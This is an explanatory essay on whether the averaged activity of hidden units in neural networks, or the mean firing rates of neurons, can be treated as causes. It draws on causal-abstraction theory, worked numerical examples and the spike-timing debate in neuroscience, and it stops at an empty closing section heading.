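# Whether the mean activity of a hidden unit can be treated as a causal variable

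## Units, averages and causal claims

An artificial neural network uses layers of simple elements to turn an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output. The elements between the input and the output are called hidden units. For each input, a hidden unit outputs a single number, called its activation. If the input is a string of words, the unit outputs one number for each position in the string. Training adjusts the weights on the connections between units until the network's outputs are correct often enough. Because nobody assigns each unit a role, anyone who wants to know what a unit contributes has to find out after training.

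One popular method comes from brain imaging. A researcher runs the network on two kinds of input, averages a unit's activation over each kind and compares the two averages. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), for instance, recorded the activations of units in large language models at the end of grammatical sentences and their ungrammatical counterparts, and took the absolute values. It then compared the two sets with a t-test, which weighs the difference between two means against the scatter around them, and kept the 1% of units with the largest result. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) also selects units by significant differences between conditions, but then sets the selected units to zero to test whether they play a causal role.

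Inferring a unit's causal role from a difference in its average activity can fail. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) looked in 11 language models for the units behind reasoning about other people's beliefs. They contrasted ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about an out-of-date photograph, then zeroed the top-ranked 1% of units. Accuracy on tests of such reasoning did not fall significantly further than when they zeroed random units or the lowest-ranked ones. For mathematics, they picked units by contrasting hard with easy arithmetic, and on one benchmark zeroing the lowest-ranked units did significantly more damage than zeroing the top ones. Ten stories of each kind are few for picking units, and Jamaa and colleagues call for broader stimuli. Still, the results are enough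 to show that a unit's average activity can differ between conditions without the unit helping to produce the behaviour. Understanding how this happens requires separating what the network computes from what an observer computes about it.

### The network as a causal model

One run of a network on one input is a forward pass. In the simplest design, a unit in the first hidden layer multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed function:

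h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Units in the next layer do the same with the activations of the first, and so on up to the output. The transformers used in current language models contain more complicated steps, some of which combine several positions in a text, but every activation is still a fixed function of earlier numbers.

This is enough to make a network a structural causal model, the standard formal object in Judea Pearl's theory of causation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) lists the four parts of such a model: exogenous variables, whose values come from outside; endogenous variables, whose values the model determines; a function that computes each endogenous variable from other variables; and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. In a network, the input is exogenous, the activations and output are endogenous, and the layer formulas are the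 functions. In the paper's words, "the compute graph is the causal graph". *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) proves the result for networks without loops in a few lines, by noting that each layer is a function of the one before and that the inputs may depend on outside noise. A recurrent network, which feeds activations back into itself, must first be unfolded into successive time steps, because a loop can leave the model without a unique probability distribution. If a network draws random numbers as it runs, those are additional exogenous variables. The causal model here is the network itself, so none of this implies that the network has learned anything about causes in the world.

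The causal reading adds a definition of intervention to the formulas. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes, and lets the rest of the system respond. Formally, as in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), it replaces the function for that variable with a constant and leaves every other function unchanged. The usual notation is do(h = c).

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a small numerical example. A network for a true-or-false problem receives the input [0, 1]. Its two hidden units take the values −0.34 and 0.94, and its output is −1.2. When the same input is run again with the first unit held at 1.34, the output becomes 0.48, which is above zero, so the network's answer switches to "true". The unit's value and the output both rise by 1.68. This pair of runs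 establishes, without any averaging, that the unit's activation is a cause of the output on this input.

McGrath and colleagues remark that studying a neural network is almost the opposite of most causal research, because anyone who has the weights knows the causal model with certainty, can read all its variables at once and can set any of them. But researchers don't know what the variables mean, which is a large part of why they turn to averages.

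### Recording a value and setting it

An average over a class of inputs comes from recordings, and recordings can mislead about what an intervention would do. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, give a model with three variables that makes the trouble exact. Relabelled for a network, it has an earlier unit E, the unit under study H, and an output Y:

E = N₁

H = E + N₂

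Y = H + 5E + N₃

The N terms are independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and they represent the variation caused by different inputs. H influences Y with a coefficient of 1, but E influences both H and Y.

Suppose a researcher records runs without intervening and conditions on H = 2 by selecting the runs where H happened to equal 2. The average output on those runs is 7, because E tends to be high when H is 2, averaging 1, and E adds five times its own value to the output by a separate route. If the researcher instead sets H to 2, E still averages 0 and the average output is 2.

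Suppose we also delete H from the equation for Y. Setting H to any value then has no effect on the output, but H still predicts the output rather well, and the runs on which H equals 2 still have an average output of 5. E, by contrast, has no causes in common with Y, so the average output when E equals 2 is now 10 whether we record that value or set it.

A class mean is a conditional average, the average of a unit's activations given that the input belongs to the class. Selectivity, the amount by which a unit's mean for one class exceeds its mean for the others, is the difference between two such averages. Weichwald and Peters point out that when behaviour cannot affect brain activity, for instance because it comes later, a brain variable that predicts the behaviour must cause it, share a cause with it, or both. The same holds for a forward pass, because the output comes last. To show that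 a predictive unit causes the output, a researcher therefore has to rule out only one other explanation, that the two merely share a cause. This is difficult because all the units in a network share the same input, and a change of class affects many of them at once, including units that have no effect on the output.

The average causal effect does belong to causal inquiry, but it is easy to confuse with mean activity. Chattopadhyay and colleagues define it, for a two-valued variable x and an outcome y, as the expected value of y under do(x = 1) minus its expected value under do(x = 0). The experimenter intervenes on each run and then averages the results, which does not measure the effect of an average. The averaging can also hide effects that differ across inputs. For example, a unit that raises the output on half the inputs and lowers it equally on the rest has an average effect of zero.

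### What "mean activity" can refer to

Published work uses "mean activity" and its variants for at least five quantities, only some of which have a value during a single run.

| The average runs over | What goes into it | Does it have a value on a single run? |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset | One unit's activations on all the inputs in a stated collection | No |
| One class of inputs (the class mean) | One unit's activations on the inputs of that class | No |
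| Positions or time steps | One unit's activations at the successive positions of one input | Yes, once the run has covered them all |
| Units | The activations of several units on one input | Yes |
| Repeated noisy runs | One unit's activations on the same input, with fresh noise each time | No |

A unit's mean over a dataset is not an input to any later unit, because it can vary while nothing in the run varies. If two researchers run the same network on the same sentence but average the unit's activity over different collections of texts, one may get a mean of 0.2 and the other 0.9, even though every activation in the run and the output are identical. A class mean is not an input either. Although the sentence being run belongs to some class, the mean for that class also depends on the other sentences the researcher chose to put in it.

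Researchers sometimes replace a hidden unit's activation with its mean over a dataset. This is mean ablation, one of several ways to remove a unit's signal. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, write the operation as f(x) ← E[f(x)], with the expectation taken over a dataset, and Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, mentions a sample of general text as the source of the mean. The experimenter is still intervening on the unit's activation, and the dataset mean is only the value it is set to.

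Some networks compute averages over units as they run. The language model that McGrath and colleagues studied divides the activations zᵢ at a position by their root mean square, √((1/d) Σ zᵢ²), where d is the number of units. GPT-2, an older language model, has a related step that also subtracts the plain mean over units. Later values in the network depend on these averages, so the averages are nodes in the graph and an experimenter can hold them fixed. McGrath and colleagues did this with the root mean square when they measured how much each layer adds to the output.

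An average over positions also has a value on each run. In language models that generate text from left to right, activations at later positions never influence those at earlier ones, so the average over a whole prompt can affect only what the network computes at the last position or after it. Having a value is a weak condition, because the average of any fifty scattered units has one on every run, even if no step in the network computes it. Whether such an average can still count as a cause depends on how those units act.

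If a network has no internal randomness, a hidden unit has the same activation every time the network runs on the same input, so averaging over runs adds nothing. With noise, the average describes what tends to happen, but the rest of each run depends on the unit's actual activation in that run. Neuroscientists face the same issue when they average a neuron's firing rate over trials.

In practice, a researcher may nest these averages, first averaging a unit's activations over the positions in each prompt and then averaging the results over all the prompts in a class. Only the first average has a value on a single run, but published comparisons usually report the second.

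### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose a hidden unit is more active, on average, on prompts a language model refuses to answer than on prompts it answers, and a paper reports that "this unit drives refusal". That sentence could mean four different things.

A claim that links a hidden unit's activity to refusal may mean only that the two vary together over the prompts tested. Recordings are enough to support this correlation claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They hold that if a layer's activations predict refusal, the researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it.

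The effect claim is that altering the unit makes refusals more or less frequent. Establishing it requires an intervention, and it holds for the inputs tested and the value the unit was set to. It implies very little about what the unit does, since altering a unit on which all fluent text depends would also change refusals. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) raises this worry about selecting units by difference in activation, with the objection that the method tends to find units with large activations in general, so the damage from removing them may have little to do with the ability under study.

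Joshi and colleagues also distinguish the average effect over a set of prompts from what would have happened on one particular prompt, and they hold that claims about the latter are largely unverifiable at present. This seems too strict for a network without internal noise. McGrath and colleagues define the effect on a single prompt as the difference between two runs, and anyone can carry out both. Strictness is more appropriate for claims that a unit is necessary or is the only mechanism, because other routes through the network may be able to produce the same behaviour.

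The information claim is that the unit carries a specific piece of information, such as that the request is harmful, and that later units use it to produce the refusal. Showing that a change to the unit affects the output does not establish this. Adding a fixed quantity to some activations may reliably push a model towards refusal, but Joshi and colleagues argue that such an intervention may mix several concepts or use a path that the model does not ordinarily take. The claim needs a more specific test, in which the experimenter gives the unit the activation it had on another input and checks a prediction about the result.

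Finally, the sentence may mean that the average itself is the cause. On this reading, the average claim, refusal depends on the unit's mean activity and would be the same however the activations behind that mean were distributed. The claim cannot be true of a dataset mean or a class mean on a single run, because a single run has neither. It must be about an average over positions or units, or about many runs taken together.

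Researchers often seem to word causal claims more strongly than their methods support. A typical example is the verb "encodes", which many use informally for "is decodable from". Joshi and colleagues had a language model grade 186 claims from 50 papers for the strength of the method and the strength of the language. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% used words that can be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supports. The share falls to 47.0% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are excused. Seven language models that graded the same claims agreed only moderately, and Joshi and colleagues warn against taking the count as evidence that the findings are wrong.

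A difference in mean activity between refused and answered prompts is enough to establish the correlation claim, but not the effect claim, the information claim or the average claim. The question is what else must be true of the network, and which interventions a researcher must carry out, before the difference can support any of those three.

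## When an average can be treated as a cause

We can test the claim that a behaviour depends only on a mean by comparing patterns of activity that have the same mean. Two units have a mean of 2 if both output 2, or if one outputs 4 and the other 0. If only the mean matters, both patterns must have the same effect on the rest of the network. Medicine has a well-known case in which such a test fails.

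Medical researchers once thought total blood cholesterol was an important influence on heart disease. To test this, they assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered the total. Some experiments found that a higher total increased heart disease, while others found the opposite. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, take this example from a 2004 paper by Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines. They attribute the conflicting results to the use of total cholesterol as the variable, because it is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. On the medical consensus they cite, LDL is harmful and HDL is protective. A diet that adds 20 units of LDL therefore raises the total as much as one that adds 20 units of HDL, but has the opposite effect on the heart.

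Larger experiments would not have resolved the conflict, because "raise total cholesterol by 20" describes more than one intervention. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. The mean activity of a fixed group of hidden units is their total activity divided by a constant, so setting it is ambiguous in the same way whenever the units differ in their effects.

### Exact transformations

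Rubenstein and colleagues give a definition that separates harmless averaging from the cholesterol kind. It compares a detailed causal model, whose variables are individual activations, with a coarse one, whose variables are averages. Two maps connect the models. The map τ computes the averages from the activations, and the map ω turns each intervention on the activations into an intervention on the averages. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every intervention i on the allowed list,

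τ(P^do(i)) = Q^do(ω(i))

Here P^do(i) is the distribution of the activations after intervention i, and Q^do(ω(i)) is the distribution that the coarse model predicts for the averages. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, explain the equation as two routes from the same starting point:

```
intervention i on units   ---- ω ---->   intervention ω(i) on averages
          |                                          |
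  run detailed model                          run coarse model
          v                                          v
 P^do(i), activations     ---- τ ---->   Q^do(ω(i)), averages
```

An experimenter can intervene on the units, run the network and compute the averages, or translate the intervention into one on the averages and use the coarse model to predict the result. If both methods always give the same distribution, the diagram commutes. Total cholesterol fails this test because both diets translate into the same intervention on the total, so the coarse model gives the same prediction for both, but the diets lead to different rates of heart disease.

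The map ω must also meet two conditions. Every intervention in the coarse model must correspond to at least one feasible intervention on the units. And if an experimenter can add one intervention on the units to another without undoing anything, the same must be true of their translations in the coarse model. Rubenstein and colleagues illustrate a failure of the second condition with the sum of two variables, one of which equals 1 unless an experimenter changes it. Setting the other to 0 makes the sum 1, and then setting both to 0 makes the sum 0. The second intervention only adds to the first in the detailed model, but their translations conflict because the sum cannot be held at both 1 and 0. They conclude that when all the conditions hold, the averages count as causal entities in their own right and not only as functions of the real causes.

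### Averages in a linear network

One of their theorems, numbered 11 in the paper, gives conditions under which averaging is exact. It concerns n units W₁ … Wₙ that feed into m units Z₁ … Zₘ:

Wⱼ = Eⱼ

Zᵢ = Aᵢ₁W₁ + Aᵢ₂W₂ + … + AᵢₙWₙ + Fᵢ

The E and F terms are noise with any joint distribution, and A is the table of weights. Column j of A lists the weights on the connections that leave Wⱼ. The theorem requires every column to have the same sum, a. It also restricts the experimenter to four options: do nothing, set all the W units, set all the Z units, or set all of both. Under these conditions the two means satisfy

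mean(Z) = (an/m) × mean(W) + mean(F)

and the equation is correct for interventions as well as for recordings. Rubenstein and colleagues print the slope as a/m, which would be right for the sum of the W units. Beckers and Halpern restate the result with an/m, the correct slope for their mean.

In a linear network, the effect of W on the mean of Z depends only on the mean of W if and only if every unit in W has the same sum of outgoing weights. Each Wⱼ adds its activation, multiplied by the sum of its outgoing weights, to the total of the next layer. If that sum is a for every unit, the contributions come to a(W₁ + … + Wₙ), which depends only on the mean of W. If the sums differed, moving activity from one unit to another with a different sum would change the mean of Z but not the mean of W.

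Suppose W₁ has outgoing weights 1 and 2, while W₂ has 3 and 0, so that both sum to 3. Without noise, the pattern (4, 0) produces Z values of 4 and 8, and the pattern (0, 4) produces 12 and 0. The mean of Z is 6 both times, as the theorem predicts, but Z₁ is three times as large in the second case. The theorem therefore supports a claim about the effect of one layer's mean on the next layer's mean, but not about individual units in the next layer. If the network's answer depends on Z₁ alone, the mean of W does not determine it. With a single output, each column has only one entry, so the sums are equal only if every unit has the same weight.

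The short list of allowed interventions also matters. Setting W₁ alone changes the mean of W but does not fix it, because the other units still vary from input to input. No intervention in the coarse model corresponds to this. Beckers and Halpern give the example of an election in which a coarse model replaces the votes of 99 people with totals for three groups. It is unclear what fixing voter 3's vote would mean in that model. Likewise, a researcher who sets one unit in a group of fifty has not intervened on the group's mean in the theorem's sense.

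When the weights are unequal, a weighted average may succeed where the plain mean fails. If the output is 3a₁ + a₂, for activations a₁ and a₂, the right variable is (3a₁ + a₂)/4. Janzing, Rubenstein and Schölkopf (2018), in *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series*, prove a result of this kind for averages over time. In their model, a quantity X influences a quantity Y one step later, and both also depend on their own previous values:

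Xₜ₊₁ = αXₜ + noise

Yₜ₊₁ = βXₜ + γYₜ + noise

Older values of X affect the present Y less, so the right variable is an average whose weights shrink by a constant factor with each step into the past, rather than the plain average of X over time. Any two histories of X with the same weighted average have the same effect on Y. Janzing and colleagues also show that a recording can easily mislead. By their formulas, if α = γ = 0.5 and β = 1, then when X is 1 higher at some moment, Y at that moment is on average about 0.67 higher, but holding X 1 higher at every step raises Y by 2. The numbers differ because the first describes X at a single moment, while the intervention changes X at every step. The same mismatch can arise if a researcher records a unit at one position in a text and then changes it at every position.

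### Three outputs and one mean

Real networks aren't linear throughout. An example with two hidden units shows how this matters. Their activations, a₁ and a₂, have a mean of 2, and the output depends on them in one of three ways.

| Output | Pattern (4, 0) | Pattern (0, 4) | Pattern (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ + a₂ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| a₁ − a₂ | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| max(0, a₁ − 3) + max(0, a₂ − 3) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

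With a₁ + a₂, the mean is all that matters. An experimenter who sets it to 2 need not say how.

With a₁ − a₂, the two units have opposite effects on the output, like the two kinds of cholesterol. The mean could still predict the output perfectly in recordings. If a₂ is 0 on every input a researcher tries, the output is always twice the mean, and the researcher could not tell from these recordings that raising the mean by raising a₂ would lower the output.

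Swapping the two units' activations does not change the last output, but the mean is still not sufficient. Each unit contributes only the amount by which it exceeds 3, so the same total activity can have a larger effect when it is concentrated in one unit than when it is spread over both. This failure is realistic because functions of the form max(0, x) are common in neural networks. When both activations are above 3, the output equals a₁ + a₂ − 6 and the mean is sufficient again. For example, (5, 5) and (4, 6) both give 4. The pattern (8, 2) has the same mean but gives 5, because one unit is below the threshold. An average can therefore be a valid cause over one range of patterns but not over another.

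### The same-average test

In a trained network, the formula that connects a group of units to the output is usually too complicated to judge by eye, but an experimenter can make the same comparison by intervening. The experimenter runs the network on an input, overwrites the group's activations with a pattern that has a chosen mean, computes the later layers and records the output. The experimenter then repeats this on the same input with other patterns that have that mean, and then with other means and other inputs. Each comparison uses a single input because changing the input would also change units outside the group.

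For each input, the variance of the output Y then splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | m)] + Var(E[Y | m])

where m is the mean that the experimenter imposed. E[Var(Y | m)] measures the spread among patterns with the same mean, and Var(E[Y | m]) measures the spread between different means. Adding the patterns (6, 0), (0, 6) and (3, 3), whose mean is 3, to those in the table gives a worked case. For a₁ + a₂, none of the variance lies among patterns with the same mean. For a₁ − a₂ all of it does, and for the output with thresholds about 71% does. If both parts are close to zero, the mean has passed only because the output doesn't depend on these units at all.

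Different choices of pattern detect different failures. Shuffling the activations among the units changes only which unit has each value. This reveals units with unequal or opposite effects but misses the threshold example. Setting all the units to their mean reveals thresholds. Both methods may create patterns that the network never produces by itself. To avoid this, an experimenter can copy in activations from other inputs on which the group has the same mean. A mean that passes with copied patterns but fails with shuffled ones is sufficient for the patterns that normally occur, but not for arbitrary changes.

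Beckers and Halpern object that the definition of exact transformations is too easy to satisfy when the list of allowed interventions is too short. If the list contains only "do nothing" and the input never varies, two unrelated models count as exact transformations of each other. They propose stricter definitions in which the map from activations to averages determines which interventions to consider. The averages in Theorem 11 also satisfy these stricter definitions.

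A formal measure related to the same-average test, the Causal Abstraction Error, has done well in simulations. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, calculate it by drawing a random intervention on a coarse variable, then drawing one of the detailed interventions that would realise it, and measuring how far the detailed system's response is from the coarse model's prediction. The error is the average of these discrepancies. They compared it with more than thirty other measures on ten systems, each with an explanation that researchers agree is right and deliberately broken versions of that explanation. Only causal measures reliably distinguished valid explanations from broken ones, and only when the interventions also covered variables that the explanation leaves out. The Causal Abstraction Error passed every comparison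 and could stabilise with as few as 30 sampled interventions.

Méloux and colleagues built the mappings between levels by hand for idealised systems, so 30 may be too few for a large network. But their finding about omitted variables also applies to large networks. A researcher who claims that the mean of a group determines the output should also alter units outside the group, to see whether the relation between mean and output still holds.

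The test extends to the mean of a single unit over many inputs. The outcome must then also be a quantity over those inputs, such as the proportion of prompts that a model refuses. Suppose that on each input x the unit has activation h(x) and adds s(x) × h(x) to the output. The average amount it adds is

mean(s × h) = mean(s) × mean(h) + cov(s, h)

where cov is the covariance. If s is the same on every input, the covariance is zero and the unit affects the average output only through its mean activity. Otherwise it matters which inputs have the high activations. If s is 3 on one input and 1 on another, activations of 4 and 0 add 6 on average, and activations of 0 and 4 add 2, although the unit's mean is 2 in both cases. Thresholds cause trouble here too. If a model refuses whenever the activation exceeds 3, activations of 4 and 0 lead to one refusal, while 2 and 2 lead to none. A class mean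 can therefore be a cause of a class-wide outcome only if the unit has nearly the same linear effect on every input in the class, or if the experimenter limits how the activations may vary around the mean.

### Average pooling

Some networks contain a step that makes an average sufficient by design. In average pooling, the network computes the mean of a unit's activations over all the positions in an image or a text and passes on only the result. With activations h₁ … h_T at T positions,

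p = (h₁ + … + h_T)/T

y = g(p)

where g stands for all the later layers. Any two patterns with the same p give the same y, no matter how complicated or non-linear g is, because every path from the activations to the output goes through p. The equal weights that Theorem 11 requires are present in the pooling step itself, and what happens afterwards is irrelevant.

The pooled value is also a variable that the network computes, so an experimenter can set it directly by replacing the formula for p with a constant and leaving the activations alone. If the network never averages a given set of fifty units, an experimenter can change their mean only by changing some of the units.

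The guarantee fails if any later layer also receives the unpooled activations by another route. For example, the root mean square that many language models compute over units at each position is not sufficient for the output, because later layers depend on both it and each unit's rescaled activation. The choice of what to average also matters. The output with thresholds is twice the mean of max(0, a₁ − 3) and max(0, a₂ − 3), so the mean would pass the test perfectly if the researcher averaged the activations after the thresholds.

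### When no average passes exactly

Outside such designs, exact agreement between levels may be too much to expect. Dominik Janzing, who co-wrote the 2017 definition, has become a prominent source of this objection. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) argues that the effect of changing a real macro-variable, such as a country's gross national product, depends so much on how it is changed that it is hard to find any valid consistency condition, even a weak one. In the paper's smallest example, even the apparent direction of causation depends on which variable is changed. X₁ influences Y₁, and Y₂ influences X₂. Someone who changes the mean of the two X variables through X₁ sees the mean of the Y variables move and concludes that X causes Y. Someone who changes the mean of Y through Y₂ concludes the opposite.

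The direction of causation is less of a problem in a network without loops. If all the averaged units belong to one layer, they can affect only later layers, so only the size and sign of the effect remain in doubt. Janzing and Garrido Mejia's example applies to averages that span several layers. If X₁ and Y₂ are in an early layer and X₂ and Y₁ are in a later one, the network has the structure they describe.

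In *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (2024), Zhu, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues show that a relation between averages can be confounded or unconfounded depending on how an intervention is carried out. They consider it infeasible in practice to use only unambiguous averages.

One reply is that the ambiguity stops mattering once the experimenter states how the intervention works. In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) require the model to include a rule that assigns to each intervention on the average a probability distribution over the detailed interventions that could implement it. How good a variable total cholesterol is then depends on the diets. If researchers prescribe only diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL, replacing the two with their total may lose little.

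Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, work out what this means for the size of an effect. Their subject is the social sciences and epidemiology, where treatments such as years of education or calories eaten combine many components. They hold that every causal claim about an aggregate presupposes a distribution that specifies what happens to the components, even if nobody states it. In a linear model where component j affects the outcome with coefficient βⱼ, and the experimenter changes it by dⱼ for each unit increase in the aggregate, the aggregate's effect is

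β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + … + βₖdₖ

If two hidden units have activations a₁ and a₂ and the output is 3a₁ + a₂, an experimenter can raise their mean activation by 1 in several ways. Adding 1 to both activations raises the output by 4, adding 2 to a₁ alone raises it by 6, and adding 2 to a₂ alone raises it by 2. The effect is the same for every method only when each component's effect is proportional to its weight in the aggregate, which for a mean requires equal effects, or when the components act entirely through the aggregate, as in average pooling. Tsao and colleagues remark that under these conditions the claim about the aggregate is close to trivial.

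They also rule out waiting for runs in which the aggregate happens to have the desired value, because this records the value instead of setting it. Selecting inputs on which a group's mean is high has the same problem.

Even with interventions, comparing different means can mislead if the patterns of activity differ. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) attributes the difficulty of interpreting such effects to comparisons between mismatched combinations of components, and shows that it arises even when nothing biases who receives which treatment. In an extreme case, where the output is 3a₁ + a₂, the pattern (4, 0) has a mean of 2 and gives 12, while (0, 6) has a mean of 3 and gives 6. A higher mean appears to lower the output here, even though raising either unit raises it.

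A researcher should choose the method before seeing the results. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) illustrate the danger with a dialogue in which one person predicts what an intervention on a variable will do, and another tries to carry it out. Whenever the outcome contradicts her prediction, she replies that he must have intervened on something else as well. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if an action counts as an intervention only when its results fit the model's own definition, no experiment can refute a model that fits the recordings. Something similar could happen in a same-average test if the researcher dismissed each pattern that broke the rule as unnatural. The researcher could legitimately decide beforehand to use only copied patterns, for example.

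An experimenter can measure the error that remains after that. Recent papers define abstraction error as the distance between the two routes in the commuting diagram, but they combine the distances differently. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) takes the largest divergence over all sets of coarse variables, so an error of zero means full consistency. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) aggregates the discrepancy over environments and interventions, and treats any abstraction learned from data as approximate. The choice matters most when failures are rare. If the two units with thresholds nearly always have patterns close to (2, 2), the average error will be small even though (4, 0) changes the output by 1. The average error is more useful for describing the network's ordinary behaviour, and the largest error is more useful for judging whether a deliberate intervention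 on the mean will work as predicted.

Errors can also accumulate when a researcher averages in stages, for example first over positions and then over units. Rischel and Weichwald show that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between distributions, can be larger for a whole simplification than for its steps added together. In their example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. When both are at setting 100, dropping one from the model gives a divergence of 0.22, and then dropping the other gives 0.39. The divergence between the original model and the final one is 1.52, more than twice the sum of the steps. The original model predicts a temperature above the bottom of the scale in 39% of such cases, and the final model predicts it in 0.01%. With the error measure they propose, the two steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the whole simplification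 has an error of 0.37. They prove that under this measure the total never exceeds the sum of the steps. Their proof covers variables with finitely many values, so applying it to a network would require sorting the activations into bins.

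## Mean firing rates in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have argued for decades over whether a neuron's average activity can be a cause. Neurons communicate mainly through spikes, brief electrical pulses that look much alike. In 1926, Adrian and Zotterman reported that nerve fibres in frog muscle produced spikes more often when stimulated more strongly. On the classical view, therefore, a neuron's firing rate (the number of spikes per unit of time) is what matters, and the precise timing of each spike matters little. Other theories hold that the brain relies on when neurons fire relative to one another. In *Philosophy of the Spike*, Brette (2015) argues that researchers should ask whether rates or spike times have a causal role in the brain's activity, and that the debate has gone wrong by asking which of them carries information about a stimulus.

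### Three definitions of firing rate

A firing rate is always an average of spikes, but researchers take that average over three different things. All three methods give the same number in the examples below.

| The average runs over | What the researcher counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One neuron fires 8 spikes in 0.4 seconds | 8/0.4 = 20 per second |
| Neurons | 100 neurons fire 10 spikes between them in 0.005 seconds | 10/(100 × 0.005) = 20 per second |
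| Trials | One neuron fires during the same 0.005 seconds on 10 of 100 repetitions of a stimulus | 10/(100 × 0.005) = 20 per second |

Each definition is a limit over infinitely many spikes, neurons or trials, so a measured rate is only an estimate. Brette suspects that the average over trials is the prevailing definition. Under this definition, each neuron has a rate r(t) that changes over time, and its spikes are random events that occur at that rate.

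A firing rate averaged over time or over neurons has a value on a single trial, but the average over trials is defined only for a set of trials, just as a hidden unit's class mean is defined only for a set of inputs.

Another problem with the average over time is that the brain may work too fast to use it. *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* (Gansel, 2022), a review that favours spike-timing theories, cites evidence that sensory information needs only 10 to 15 milliseconds to pass through each stage of processing. It also cites estimates that the brain's energy supply allows a cortical neuron about five spikes per second in rats and fewer than one in humans. A neuron that fires five times a second produces an average of 0.075 spikes in 15 milliseconds. The next neuron can't measure the rate of one input in that time, though it could respond to an average over many inputs.

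### Tuning curves and blood oxygen

The usual evidence for firing rates is a tuning curve, a graph of a neuron's rate against a feature of the stimulus. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex fire most when a bar at a particular angle moves across the visual field, and researchers often say that these neurons' rates "encode" the angle.

Brette replies that the blood oxygen level in the visual cortex also varies with the angle of the bar in a similar way. By the same reasoning, blood oxygen encodes the angle too. Nobody concludes that the brain computes with blood oxygen, so a tuning curve isn't enough to show that the brain computes with firing rates.

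His argument is stronger than a reminder that correlation does not imply causation, because theories based on spike timing also predict tuning curves. In one such theory, the network maintains a running estimate of the stimulus, and a neuron fires whenever a spike would reduce the error in that estimate. Neurons fire more often when there is more to correct. The rate reflects how much work the network is doing and how much energy it uses, but the correction depends on when each spike occurs. Rate-based and timing-based theories both predict that rates vary with the stimulus, so observing this variation does not show which kind is correct.

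Neurons can also respond selectively to a feature that perception does not use. Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, give an example from depth perception, which relies on small differences between the images in the two eyes. Experimenters can show images in which every bright point for one eye matches a dark point for the other. Neurons in the visual cortex respond consistently to the differences between such images, but the viewer sees no coherent depth. A researcher with only the recordings might conclude that these responses produce a perception of depth.

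### Shuffling spikes across trials

On any one trial, a neuron receives the spikes that its input neurons produce on that trial, not their averages over trials. Brette proposes testing whether this matters by delivering one input neuron's spikes from one trial together with another input neuron's spikes from a different trial. This shuffling leaves every input's average over trials unchanged, so the receiving neuron would respond as before if rates were all that mattered.

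Suppose a neuron has two inputs and fires only if both spike within a few milliseconds of each other. Each input fires at the critical moment on half the trials.

| How the two inputs fire | Average per input | Trials on which the receiving neuron fires |
|---|---|---|
| Together, on the same half of the trials | 0.5 | 50% |
| Independently | 0.5 | 25% |
| Exactly one of them on every trial | 0.5 | 0% |

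Shuffling turns the first case into the second, which halves the response. The same-average test fails here because the receiving neuron is not linear.

The third case bears on a popular argument for firing rates, which holds that spike times are too unreliable to use because a cortical neuron's spikes vary in number and timing when an experimenter repeats a stimulus. Brette imagines two neurons that can make the same correction to the network's estimate. Either may fire on a given trial, but only one does, because a second spike would spoil the estimate. A recording of just one neuron would look noisy, even though the pair is perfectly coordinated.

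Some evidence from recordings suggests that the variation is not just noise. When experimenters repeatedly inject the same fluctuating current into a neuron in a brain slice, it spikes at the same times to within about a millisecond. In the visual cortex, the activity of other neurons on the same trial accounts for much of a neuron's departure from its average response. The variation rules out theories in which every spike must come at a fixed time after the stimulus, but most timing theories concern the order or coincidence of spikes in different neurons.

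### When spikes reduce to rates

According to Brette, the view that the brain computes with rates assumes that every neuron has a rate r(t), that its spikes are random events that occur at that rate, and that the rate depends only on the rates of its input neurons. He finds the third assumption the most doubtful because the input rates can affect a neuron only through the spikes that arrive.

He concludes that a rate can be a cause only if a model of spikes reduces to a model of rates, which is the same requirement as the commuting diagram for averages of hidden units. If S turns input spikes into output spikes, R computes rates from spikes and f turns input rates into output rates, then

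R(S(spikes)) = f(R(spikes))

must hold for all the spike patterns that occur.

Physicists can relate the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without following each molecule, so such a reduction is possible. Brette accepts the comparison but points out that molecules in a gas play essentially the same role, while learning gives neurons different connections and therefore different roles. The gas laws were also well established before anyone derived them from mechanics. Neuroscientists have good models of how spikes affect neurons but no comparable laws for rates.

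### The case for rates

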